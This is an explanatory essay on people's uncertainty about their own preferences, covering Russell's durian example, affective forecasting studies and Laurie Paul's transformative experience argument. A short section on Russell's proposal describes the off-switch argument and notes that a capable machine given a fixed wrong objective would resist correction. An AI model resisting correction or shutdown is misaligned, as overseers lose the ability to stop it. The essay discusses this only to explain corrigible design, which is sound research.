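# How AI systems should account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences

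## What it means to be unsure of your own preferences

A preference is a person's ranking of one possible outcome above another. People often do not know their own preferences, although economists and decision theorists usually assume that they do. Someone may have no idea whether she will enjoy a food she has never eaten or a job she has never done, or she may feel sure and be wrong. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers want to build machines that act on people's preferences, and those machines will sometimes serve people who cannot say what they prefer.

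In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates uncertainty about one's own preferences with the durian, a strong-smelling fruit from Southeast Asia. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace wrote in 1869 that it "surpasses in flavour all other fruits of the world", while Alan Davidson's *Oxford Companion to Food* includes a comparison to "sewage, stale vomit, skunk spray and used surgical swabs". Russell avoided trying durian before his book came out, so he did not know whether he would like it. He could have found out by eating some, or looked for other evidence, such as how his DNA compared with that of people who love or hate durian, but thinking harder would not have told him. He suggests that many people are in the same position about future careers, partners and retirements.

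Russell's definition of a preference in chapter 2 is demanding. He imagines you watching two films, each showing a future life you might lead in so much detail that watching it amounts to living it. Unless you are indifferent, your preference is the life you would pick afterwards. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines preferences more technically, as rankings of lotteries over complete futures, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each.

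Russell himself says that nobody can watch such films. His definition is meant to separate preferences from choices, a distinction many economists have not made. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) explains that, on the view known as revealed preference, a person prefers A to B if and only if she never picks B when she could have A. If that were all a preference was, nobody could be wrong about her own, and a woman who always refuses durian would simply prefer not to eat it. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view and treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. Russell also connects preferences to behaviour, writing in chapter 7 that a preference with no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. But he treats the choices people actually make as evidence of their preferences, and that evidence can mislead.

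A ranking of outcomes is enough for choosing between certainties, but choosing between risks also requires utilities, which are numbers for how strongly a person favours each outcome. The expected utility of a risky option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Russell's example in chapter 2 sets a certain $10 million against a 1 percent chance of slightly more than $1 billion. The gamble is worth a dollar more on average, yet most people would take the certain money. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of the billion would tempt them, they said about 50 percent. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning ten million has a utility of 1, their answer implies a utility of about 2 for the billion, since half of 2 is 1. The 1 percent gamble then has an expected utility of only 0.02. Someone who has never tasted durian has trouble before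 reaching this calculation, because she does not know what utility to give to eating it.

### Four ways of not knowing which you want

"I don't know which I want" can mean several things. Russell names two kinds of preference uncertainty and two other sources of doubt that are easy to confuse with them.

Not knowing whether you like durian is an example of **epistemic preference uncertainty**, which means not knowing a fact about your own likes that you could learn by trying something or from other evidence.

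**Computational preference uncertainty** is not knowing which option one prefers because the consequences are too complex to work out. Russell's example is a choice between two positions in the board game Go. A player may know that she wants to win but be unable to follow all the ways each game might go, since Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. More thought does help with this kind of uncertainty, and a player with unlimited powers of calculation would have none. This matters when inferring preferences from behaviour. Russell points out in the 2022 essay that a machine that assumed a chess player was perfectly rational might well infer from her blunder that she preferred to lose.

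Sometimes people are unsure what they prefer because the options are too vague. They often have to choose between descriptions with so little detail that, in Russell's view, they barely count as choices. At other times, people know what they like but are unsure what an option will give them, which is ordinary uncertainty about the world.

Real decisions mix all of these. Russell imagines a girl about to leave high school whose careers counsellor offers her "librarian" or "coal miner". She reasonably answers that she is unsure which she prefers. We can call her Harriet, Russell's name elsewhere in the book for the person a machine assists. Her answer covers four gaps, and each needs a different remedy.

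| Source of doubt | What Harriet does not know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Whether she minds coal dust more than book dust | A week's trial of each job, or evidence from people like her |
| Computational | How she would make the best of each career | Time, advice, help with planning |
| Vague option | Which library, which mine, what pay and hours | A fuller description |
| The world | Whether the local mine has a long-term future | News about the mine |

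In an endnote to chapter 2, Russell explains that the counsellor is asking Harriet to compare two probability distributions over complete futures, one beginning with each job, assuming that she acts as well as possible in every future. If she shrugs and says "librarian", her answer is only weak evidence about the life she would prefer, so Russell thinks it is a bad idea to equate preferences with choices of this sort.

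The two films remove all four gaps. Harriet breathes the coal dust, sees how each career turns out, misses no detail, and finds out whether the mine closes. So Russell can maintain that there is already an answer to which life she prefers, "based on who you are now", even though she cannot give it. Some psychologists doubt that such an answer always exists. The thought experiment also assumes that watching a whole life as a miner would reveal Harriet's preferences without changing them.

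Epistemic preference uncertainty can be formally restated as uncertainty about the world, as Russell says in a note to chapter 7. Being unsure whether I like durian is equivalent to being sure that I like likable things and unsure whether durian is one of them. The economist John Harsanyi made this move standard in game theory in the 1960s. Russell calls it a trick because it turns a fact about the person into a property of the fruit. The mathematics is the same either way, but the two kinds of uncertainty call for different evidence. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) separates learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. It models a person who knows every objective feature of the goods on sale but still does not know which of them will please her, so more facts about the goods would not help her. A machine trying to help someone therefore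 needs this distinction to decide whether to look for evidence about the options or about the person.

### Being wrong, and coming to want something else

So far Harriet has known that she is unsure of her preferences. She may instead make a preference error, which is a false belief, held without doubt, about what one will like. In Russell's example, Harriet is convinced that she will hate durian and always avoids it, until someone slips a piece into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. Delaney and two colleagues give a real case, in which one of them had assumed that celeriac was not tasty, then tried it and found that she liked it.

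Errors about one's own preferences are hard to spot because they look like knowledge. If Harriet has never tried durian, she may refuse it as firmly as someone who tried it and got sick. Russell therefore warns that a machine cannot assume her actions reflect accurate knowledge of her preferences. Some of her actions rest on long experience and others on prejudice or fear of the unfamiliar.

When people wrongly expect to dislike something, that mistake is also likely to last. In the model that Delaney and colleagues built, trying something new means giving up whatever else a person could have bought with the money. She still tries things that look promising, so she finds out if she was wrong to expect to like them. But she may never buy something she wrongly expects to dislike, so over a lifetime her remaining errors tend to be pessimistic. Her choices also become steadier because she has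 stopped experimenting, and an observer could easily mistake that for self-knowledge.

They tested this online with fictitious goods. In each round, a player had a budget to spend on whichever goods were available. Every good had a fixed value for that player, but at first she saw only an estimate with a random error, equally likely to be too high or too low. Buying one unit revealed the true value. As predicted, players came to undervalue the goods on average, and their losses from poor choices shrank but didn't disappear. They also made more mistakes than the theory allowed for. Because the values were assigned, the result shows how people explore, not how well they know their own tastes. If anything, the set-up made learning too easy, because one bite of a real food rarely reveals exactly how much a person likes it.

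When Harriet does find out, for example by eating the fruit salad, she has undergone a **preference update**, which means she has learned more about preferences she already had. In a **preference change**, her preferences themselves become different. Russell illustrates this with the legend of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing and knew that their song lured sailors onto the rocks. He had his crew bind him to the mast and told them to ignore anything he said while he listened. The song would make him want to go to the Sirens, which he had not wanted before.

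Both cases differ from getting news. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a person choosing between two lottery tickets, who is indifferent until she learns that the left-hand ticket has won. She now prefers that ticket, but only because she always preferred winning. They call the preference for the ticket "derived" and the preference for winning "fundamental", and argue that people's fundamental preferences sometimes change too.

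It can be hard to tell an update from a change. Russell notes that people's preferences about medical treatment and end-of-life care often shift dramatically once they become seriously ill, and he treats this as change. Some of it could be update, if the patient has learned what the illness is like and judges it by the standards she always had. She would make the same request to her doctor either way, but the difference affects whether her later preferences should overrule her earlier ones. After an update, she is better informed, and her earlier self would have reason to accept her later judgment. After a change, there are two sets of preferences and no obvious reason to let either overrule the other.

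### Russell's proposal and his two claims

Russell raises all this because of how he wants people to build AI. Under what he calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. People seldom manage to state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with the wrong objective will pursue it anyway and resist correction. In chapter 7 he proposes three principles instead:

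1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

In the 2022 essay, Russell counts inaction, requests, commands, and even artifacts and social structures as behaviour. The second principle is supposed to keep people in control. Suppose that Robbie, Russell's name for Harriet's machine, is about to act and she reaches for the off switch. Robbie wants to satisfy her preferences and knows it may have misjudged them. It reasons that she would reach for the switch only if the action went against her preferences, so it lets her turn it off. The argument is attractive, but it assumes that Harriet knows what she prefers. If she is wrong about her preferences, she may reach for the switch even when the action would satisfy them.

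The mathematical version, an assistance game, makes the same assumption in its basic form. Harriet and Robbie both act, and both receive a reward that depends on what they do and on her preferences, usually written θ. Harriet knows θ but Robbie does not, so it starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches her. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists humans who do not know their own preferences as one possible extension of this game. Recent work often keeps the simpler version. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human knows the objective and the robot does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference vary from round to round, but the human still chooses each action based on the current one.

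In chapter 9, Russell claims that Harriet's uncertainty about her own preferences "does not cause any particular problems" for his approach. Robbie learns by observing what she does, she learns by observing her own reactions to experience, and he sees no obstacle to their doing both at once. He cites a 2019 algorithm by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that allows for this. But a note to chapter 8 describes a Harriet who does not yet know her preferences as "perhaps the next elaboration in line", so the claim sounds more like a well-founded expectation than a finished result. It is also contested. After writing the chapter, Russell discovered that the philosopher Laurie Paul had already used the durian to make the same point about uncertainty, and had concluded that it was fatal for ordinary decision theory.

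His second claim is that Robbie may know Harriet's preference better than she does. If Robbie could detect that she has a strong genetic predisposition to despise the taste of durian, it would have very little doubt about what she would think of the fruit, while she would have no idea. Whether genetic data can support such a prediction is an empirical question, as is whether any data about Harriet would let a machine predict her preferences better than she can.

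The first claim seems most likely to hold for plain epistemic uncertainty, where θ is a fixed fact that neither Harriet nor Robbie knows yet. It seems less likely to hold for preference errors, because they distort the choices Robbie learns from, and for preference change, because θ itself changes. The rest of the text tests both claims. If the second is true even some of the time, there is a practical problem that the first does not address, which is what Robbie should do when it is nearly certain that Harriet will hate the durian she has just ordered.

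## How well people predict what they will enjoy

When Harriet turns down durian, she is relying on an affective forecast, a prediction of how a future event or experience will make her feel. If such forecasts are nearly always right, preference errors are rare and Robbie can take her word for what she likes. Psychologists have been testing these forecasts since the early 1990s, usually by asking people how they expect to feel about something and then asking how they feel once it has happened. Enjoyment is only part of preference, since Harriet might rank a hard and useful life above a pleasant one, but it accounts for most of her preferences about fruit.

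People know that they will feel bad if they lose their jobs and good after a run, but they have more trouble predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last.

### A week of yogurt

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people to predict how their liking for plain yogurt and short pieces of music would change over a week, then had them eat the yogurt and hear the music every day. People most often predicted that they would like each thing less by the end, even when they went on to like it more or dislike it less. The actual changes varied a good deal between people in size and direction, and people's predictions had little or no relation to the changes they experienced.

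This failure was limited to predicting how tastes would change. Tastes were fairly stable over the week, so someone who loathed yogurt on the first day probably still disliked it on the last and could have said so in advance.

People were probably applying a general rule that repetition causes boredom, which does hold in some conditions. *Is variety the spice of life* describes an experiment in which people heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession and enjoyed it much less after the sixth. The article argues that boredom depends on the rate of repetition, and one pot of yogurt a day leaves plenty of time to recover. If Robbie is ordering a month of breakfasts, it will learn more from what Harriet leaves in the fridge than from asking her beforehand how soon she will tire of them.

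### Feelings that fade sooner than expected

People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings, a tendency called the impact bias that the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson are known for studying. In 1998 they and three colleagues reported how happy 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin expected to be after their tenure decisions, which determine whether an academic gets a permanent post. On a seven-point scale, the professors predicted an average happiness of 3.4 over the first five years after a refusal, but people the university had refused within the past five years reported 4.7. The professors also overestimated how happy tenure would make them, predicting 5.9, while recent recipients reported 5.2.

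The recently refused group had only seven people, and they were not the people who had made the forecasts. Perhaps those who most dreaded refusal worked hardest to avoid it. To address this problem, the same team compared forecasts and feelings in the same people. They questioned voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas and telephoned 25 of them a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected their happiness to fall to 4.1, but it was 5.3, slightly higher than before the vote. This sample was also small.

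Of the explanations Gilbert and Wilson offer for why people mispredict their feelings, focalism and immune neglect have had the most attention. In focalism, a person imagining a lost election thinks about the election and forgets the deadlines, dinners and phone calls that will fill the same month. In immune neglect, people don't allow for how good they are at making themselves feel better about bad news, because they do it without noticing. The losing voters had warmed to the new governor within a month, before he took office, though they had not expected to.

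People repair bad moods much more than they improve good ones, so immune neglect should cause bigger errors in predictions about bad events than about good ones, and in these studies it did. Students without a partner predicted almost exactly how happy students with partners were, but students who had never been through a break-up greatly overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after one.

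Overestimating bad feelings more than good ones distorts choices more than overestimating both equally. If Harriet expected every feeling to be twice as strong as it turned out, she would still rank her options correctly and take the right gambles, because doubling every utility changes no comparison. But suppose she doubles only the bad feelings, and is considering a job with an even chance of raising her happiness by 5 points or lowering it by 4. The job is worth half a point to her on average, but she counts the bad outcome as a loss of 8, gets an average of minus 1.5 and turns the job down. She therefore never discovers her mistake, like the people in the model by Delaney and colleagues who wrongly expect to dislike certain foods.

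### Today's appetite and tomorrow's tastes

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, point out that the easiest way for people to start predicting what they will want is with what they want now. People then adjust for whatever will be different. This works perfectly if their tastes are stable, but when their tastes change, they tend to adjust too little.

The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this error projection bias and in 2003 gave it a simple formula. Write u(c, s) for the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hungry or full. Someone who is now in state s′ and will be in state s later predicts

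(1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she assumes that she will feel later exactly as she feels now. Say that a pie is worth 10 to Harriet when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. If she shops hungry for a time when she will be full, and her α is one half, she values the pie at 6 and buys too many.

Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Some workers were hungry when they chose, which should have made no difference to what they picked for the following week. But among those due to get the snack after lunch, 42 percent of the hungry workers picked something unhealthy, compared with 26 percent of those who had just eaten.

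A later experiment measured the error in money by having people bid for snacks. Hungry people bid about 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. The errors came from how people judged taste and hardly at all from how they judged healthiness. These errors are small and among the easier ones for a machine to correct, because their direction is known. The machine can also ask a hungry person again after they have eaten.

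Over longer periods, people project their current tastes onto the future. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said they had changed a lot in the past decade and expected to change little in the next. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion. In one of their studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a concert today by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

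Inflation could explain some of that gap, and people may also exaggerate how much they have changed. If the illusion is real, it is a different kind of mistake from deciding you hate durian without trying it. Harriet may be right about which music she likes now, but she wrongly assumes that her taste won't change. Her opinion of how she will want to live at seventy therefore deserves less weight than her opinion of what she wants for dinner.

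### Cold water and the choice of yardstick

All these studies compare a forecast with a feeling, so researchers must specify which feeling they mean. Kahneman and Snell use the term experienced utility for how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts, as distinct from whether people choose it or how they remember it. A 1993 experiment by Kahneman and three colleagues shows the difference most clearly.

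Each of 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, each held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by about a degree, which made it less unpleasant but still unpleasant. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

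Choosing the long trial was a mistake if what matters is the total discomfort felt from moment to moment, because it contained everything in the short trial plus another half-minute of pain. Kahneman argues that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and pay little attention to its length. He distinguishes the experiencing self, which sat through the pain, from the remembering self, which makes the decisions.

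Russell replies in chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* that a person's preferences need not match the sum of their momentary feelings. This fits his definition of preferences as rankings of whole futures. Adding up momentary feelings is a sound way to score a future only if the value of each moment doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. People often reject that condition. Many would, without making any mistake in arithmetic, prefer a life that starts badly and improves to one with the same moments in reverse order.

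The reply shows only that the students may have been right. Perhaps they cared about ending on a better note, or had lost track of the extra 30 seconds and would have changed their minds if someone had pointed them out. Russell's test does not settle which explanation is correct. The students had in effect watched both of his films by living through both trials, and they still had to choose from memory. If people don't remember how long an episode lasted, they might also overlook length when choosing between two whole lives they had watched.

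How accurately people seem to predict their feelings depends on what their forecasts are compared with. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, followed 209 people in Australia for a week. Each evening the participants forecast their feelings for the next day on scales from 0 to 100. Their phones prompted them nine times during that day to report how they felt, and in the evening they rated the day as a whole. The forecasts overestimated negative feelings by nearly 6 points relative to the ratings made during the day, but showed no detectable error relative to the evening ratings. Forecasts seem to resemble memories more than experience, perhaps because people base them on memories.

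### How much of the error lies in the question

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) challenged the impact bias more directly. In the usual procedure, people imagine an event, such as an election defeat, and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they report how happy they are in general, without being reminded of the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that people answer the first question as if it were about the election. If so, researchers were comparing a forecast of how people would feel about the election with a report of how they felt in general.

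One study asked 394 students to predict how happy they would be if Barack Obama beat John McCain in the 2008 presidential election, then asked about their happiness after he won. When the later question was about happiness in general, both camps had overestimated how much the result would affect their happiness, McCain's supporters by far the most. When it was about their happiness with Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had accurately predicted how unhappy they would be, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. In a follow-up with other students, at least 75 percent of those asked the general question said they had thought it was about the election result.

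The team then clarified the question. Students predicted how they would feel in general in the week after getting an exam grade. Some first answered a separate question about their feelings towards the grade itself, so that they wouldn't take the general question to be about the grade. Most got a worse grade than they had expected. Among these students, the average error was 1.9 points on a nine-point scale with the usual wording and 0.6 with the clarified version, so the wording accounted for about two thirds of the bias in this case.

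Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, mixed conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. They recalculated two of the averages. The table gives the size of the overestimate in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

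| What researchers asked people afterwards | Levine's estimate | Wilson and Gilbert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| Feelings in general, at once | 0.16 | – |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, at once | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without disputed studies |

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call a two-minute gap a delay, since people must still have the event in mind. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) tested this experimentally in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. People who had read only a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death predicted how bad the full story would make them feel, averaging 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings straight after the full story averaged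 4.3. Those who first answered a few questions about the writing averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a dull two-minute video averaged 2.9.

This result does the most to reconcile the two sides, because the forecast was nearly right for the moment of reading and badly wrong two minutes later. Harriet may know quite well how much something will hurt but have little idea how soon the hurt will fade. Wilson and Gilbert's figures suggest that she also overestimates how much it will hurt. But even on those figures, people are worst at predicting their general mood some time after the event.

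People can predict either their general mood after an event or their feelings about the event itself. Levine and colleagues argue that feelings about the event are often the better guide to action. They cite a diary study in which people's everyday moods were the same a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001 as before, although the same people felt intense sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. An AI system that judged events only by their effect on average mood would wrongly conclude that the attacks had mattered little to these people. This is another reason to doubt that people's preferences are just the sum of their feelings over time.

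### Getting the order right

Someone choosing between two holidays needs to know which they will enjoy more, but it may not matter if they overrate both. The psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling therefore distinguished absolute accuracy (how close a forecast comes to the feeling) from relative accuracy (whether higher forecasts go with stronger feelings). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions*, they reanalysed the raw data from 11 studies and found that forecasts were poor in absolute terms but better in relative terms, a less negative conclusion than the literature had reached.

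Mathieu and Gosling found a weak average correlation between predicted and actual feelings, which Levine and colleagues give as 0.28. Assuming normal distributions, if you pick two people at random, the one who expected to feel better will actually feel better about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the Obama study, the correlation reached 0.89 for feelings about the election, but that figure combines Democrats and Republicans, and a Democrat needs little self-knowledge to predict being happier about Obama's victory than a Republican would be. The correlation for feelings about the exam grade was 0.31. Levine and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to their own design, since a "lower grade than expected" could mean anything from just below the expected grade to a fail.

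When everyone in a study faces the same event, a correlation like this compares one person with another, but Robbie needs to know whether Harriet can rank her own options. The 2026 study by Moeck and colleagues is more useful for this because its participants made forecasts day after day. When someone forecast that her positive feelings the next day would be 10 points above her usual level, they were 2.6 points above it on average. In a second study, 69 people in the United States named each morning the thing they were least looking forward to that day. For every extra point of bad feeling they expected from it, they felt about half a point more.

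Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate in everyday life. That is mostly fair for average levels. Errors about the next day were under 6 points in 100, and errors about the dreaded events were about a sixth of a point on a five-point scale, although people overestimated their negative feelings over a whole week by 16 points relative to their ratings in the moment. The conclusion seems to overstate how well people can tell good days from bad ones. But some of the shortfall has nothing to do with self-knowledge. If Harriet forecasts a miserable Tuesday because of a meeting that someone then cancels, her forecast will be wrong even though she was right about how meetings make her feel.

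In *Divergent directions of bias*, Feng and Lu (2026) asked younger and older adults to forecast their reactions to events from verbal descriptions, then had them rate their feelings a week later while looking at related pictures. The two age groups' forecasts were biased in different directions. Looking at a picture is a poor substitute for living through the event, but if the result holds up, Robbie would make some people's forecasts worse by marking down everyone's by the average error.

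### Knowing what drove a choice

Harriet can also tell Robbie why she chose something, which is a different kind of self-report. Say she is renting a flat and weighs up the rent, the size and the journey to work. A simple model gives each flat a score:

score = w₁ · rent + w₂ · size + w₃ · journey

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much each feature matters to her, and the weights for rent and journey will be negative. A researcher who observes enough of her choices can estimate the weights and compare them with what she says they are.

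Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested in five studies whether people can accurately report how they make choices. People chose between options with several features and then described how they thought they had chosen. The method also allowed for people who do not weigh every feature, such as someone choosing a flat who looks only at the rent. People's descriptions were often correct, and more accurate than those of informed observers. The comparison with observers was meant to rule out the possibility that people have no insight into their own choices and merely repeat common sense about what anyone would look for in a flat.

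This counts against the popular idea that people have little insight into themselves, and it means Robbie should ask Harriet for her reasons as well as watching what she picks. It doesn't show whether she will be happy in the flat. She could give size a lot of weight, know that she does, and still hate the journey for two years.

### Which forecasts Robbie can rely on

Harriet's forecasts are most dependable when she predicts whether something familiar will be pleasant or unpleasant, or how she will feel about a specific event while she is thinking about it. Her account of what she considered when choosing is also good evidence. Robbie can start from these and should depart from them only for a specific reason, such as knowing that she wrote the shopping list before lunch.

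Her forecasts of how long a bad feeling will last are much less accurate, and she usually expects it to last longer than it does. She is also much worse at predicting how repetition will change her liking for something and what she will want in ten years. For these forecasts, reports from people who have already had the experience may be a better guide than her imagination. The accuracy of her comparisons between ordinary days and events falls in between. They are informative, but a small difference between two forecasts is weak evidence that she will enjoy one more than the other.

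None of these findings show how often people misjudge whether they will like a food they haven't tried. Most of the studies measure emotions after events that everyone broadly understands. A student who has never failed an exam still knows what disappointment is like, but Harriet has no comparable experience to help her predict whether she will like durian.

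## Experiences that cannot be judged until they are had

The philosopher Laurie Paul thinks a lack of comparable experience is a deeper problem than the risk of a wrong guess, because nobody can estimate the value of some experiences, even roughly, before having them. Her main example is having a first child. People usually make such decisions by imagining what the experience would be like, and Paul concludes that they cannot choose rationally in that way. If she is right, people have no sensible estimate to give an AI system about some of the decisions where they most need its help.

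### Four premises about a first child

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what that kind of experience is like and she could not have learned this any other way. She borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. The philosopher David Lewis similarly argued that no lessons, however thorough, can teach someone the taste of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread.

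An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone fundamentally cares about. Eating durian will teach Harriet what it tastes like but probably won't change her values. Having a first child may teach someone what parenthood is like and also change their values. Paul reserves the term **transformative experience** for experiences that do both. In the terms used so far, an epistemically transformative experience involves epistemic preference uncertainty that only having the experience can remove, while a personally transformative one changes the person's preferences.

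Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, makes an argument that needs only the epistemic kind. Its premises are roughly these:

1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give each outcome at least an approximate value.
2. When people decide in the usual way whether to have a child, the value that matters most is what each life would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what having a first child is like before having one.
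4. Someone who does not know what an experience is like cannot know its value to her, even approximately.

It follows that people cannot rationally choose to have a child, or to stay childless, based on what they think having one would be like. They might guess correctly, but Paul would call that luck. They can still choose rationally for other reasons, such as needing an heir or more help on the farm, as people often did in the past.

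Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown, but Paul argues that they don't help here. Under one of them, maximin, you pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use it to choose the plain steak over the more adventurous seafood without knowing how likely the seafood is to be bad, but she has to know how unpleasant a chewy, fishy dinner would be. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how unpleasant it could be, so they can't use maximin to decide whether to try it.

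### How new is the experience?

Many critics reject the premise that nobody can know what having a first child is like until they have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their objections. Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what it is like. Krishnamurthy makes a similar case for babysitting and even for raising a cat. Sharadin points out that parents tend to be short of sleep and money, and that many childless people know how that feels.

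Paul replied to Harman that she might have known what parenthood was like, in which case it would not have been transformative for her. This reply is consistent, but it narrows the argument. Whether the argument applies to Harriet now depends on her history, and finding out how many prospective parents it covers would require studying them. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague survey expectant parents before and after the birth, to see whether they feel they have learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise. But a parent could feel this and still have predicted quite accurately how much she would like having a child. Comparing parents' forecasts with their later feelings would test Paul's argument more directly.

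The claim that people cannot judge an experience until they have had it is most convincing for new senses. Someone considering parenthood can learn a little about it by babysitting, but a person blind from birth has had no comparable way to sample sight.

### Knowing that you will like it

Harriet may be able to know that she will like an experience even if she cannot know how it will feel. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that partial knowledge is often enough to estimate rationally how desirable an experience would be. In one of their examples, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience, though none of them can describe it. It seems rational to look. McKinnon gives a real case, in which a trans person is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. Transitioning can be rational for that person even if they don't know what it will be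 like, because the alternative is so bad.

Paul anticipated something like this. She argues that describing an outcome as "delicious" or "disgusting" doesn't tell you its value, because you also need to know how intense the experience will be. This is a fair demand, since expected utility depends on intensity. But people can convey how strongly they feel about a taste without conveying the taste itself. If Harriet is told that most newcomers to Vegemite would pay $20 to avoid a second slice, she learns something about the value of tasting it.

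In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), the philosophers Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson point out that Paul's conclusion is conditional. She argues that transformative choices cannot be rational if we assume what she regards as our culture's model of rational decision-making, in which people compare lives by what each would be like for them.

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, then asks what gives an experience value on this model. It may have value for Harriet because she cares about how it feels. If so, she only needs evidence about whether she will like it and how much, and doesn't need to know beforehand what it feels like. Alternatively, the feeling may have value in itself, whatever her response to it. Paul sometimes writes as if more intense experiences had more of this value. Bykvist objects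 that not even wine connoisseurs think so, since the best wine isn't the one with the most acidity, sweetness and tannin.

The first reading fits better with the idea that a preference is a person's own ranking, and on that reading Paul's fourth premise is false. Harriet will find it harder to judge whether she will like durian if she doesn't know what it tastes like, but other evidence can help her.

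Paul suggests that people can make these choices rationally by asking whether they want to discover what a new life is like, instead of trying to predict how it will feel. Bykvist thinks this is sensible for trying durian, where curiosity is a good enough reason and little is at stake. It works less well for bigger decisions. Someone who joined a war to find out how fighting felt would sound frivolous, and whether the war was just ought to matter more. Having a child also affects other people, including the child.

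Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, accepts that moral considerations matter but says they often leave the decision open. She describes a man blind from birth who is considering an operation to give him sight. He could then watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would probably get around less well because he would lose skills built up over a lifetime. No moral rule settles the choice. He wants to know what each life would be like so that he can understand what he is giving up, and that is not a frivolous concern. Bykvist's objection therefore limits Paul's argument but does not refute it.

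### Putting odds on your own tastes

Paul's first premise requires a person to be able to give each outcome an approximate value. Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that a weaker requirement is enough. If she doesn't know an outcome's utility, she can assign a probability to each value it might have. This treats her uncertainty about her own tastes as another uncertainty about the world, much like the move from Harsanyi that Russell calls a trick.

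Pettigrew imagines a survey in which 70 percent of parents assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 percent assign a low one. Without other evidence, Harriet might reasonably use the same odds for herself. If the first group is 10 points better off than they would have been without children, and the second group is 20 points worse off, her expected gain from having a child is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. If the second group is instead 30 points worse off, she has an expected loss of 2 points. Harriet therefore needs to know how glad or sorry parents are, as well as how many are glad, and Paul thinks the strength of those feelings is hard for someone without children to grasp.

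One worry is that Harriet may not know which values to consider. In a 2014 blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, Pettigrew answers that utilities are just numbers and that common sense usually narrows the range. Whatever Vegemite tastes like to her, eating it will be better than severe pain and less valuable than seeing a loved one happy.

Paul replied in the comments with a dilemma. If a bare number is enough for a rational choice, people can't narrow the range by imagining themselves as parents, so choosing to have a child becomes "a roll of a many-sided die". If a bare number isn't enough, they must also know what lived experience it represents, which they can't know in advance. Pettigrew took the first option. He pointed out that doctors are often very unsure whether a drug will work for a particular patient and use statistics to reduce that uncertainty.

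Paul agreed that orthodox decision theory can deal with Vegemite like this. She accepted that the method could extend to epistemically transformative experiences in general, but said it was normatively unacceptable for a decision as serious as having a child. This is an important concession, because her original argument was that no rationally acceptable value was available. Her remaining objection is to basing the choice entirely on evidence from other people.

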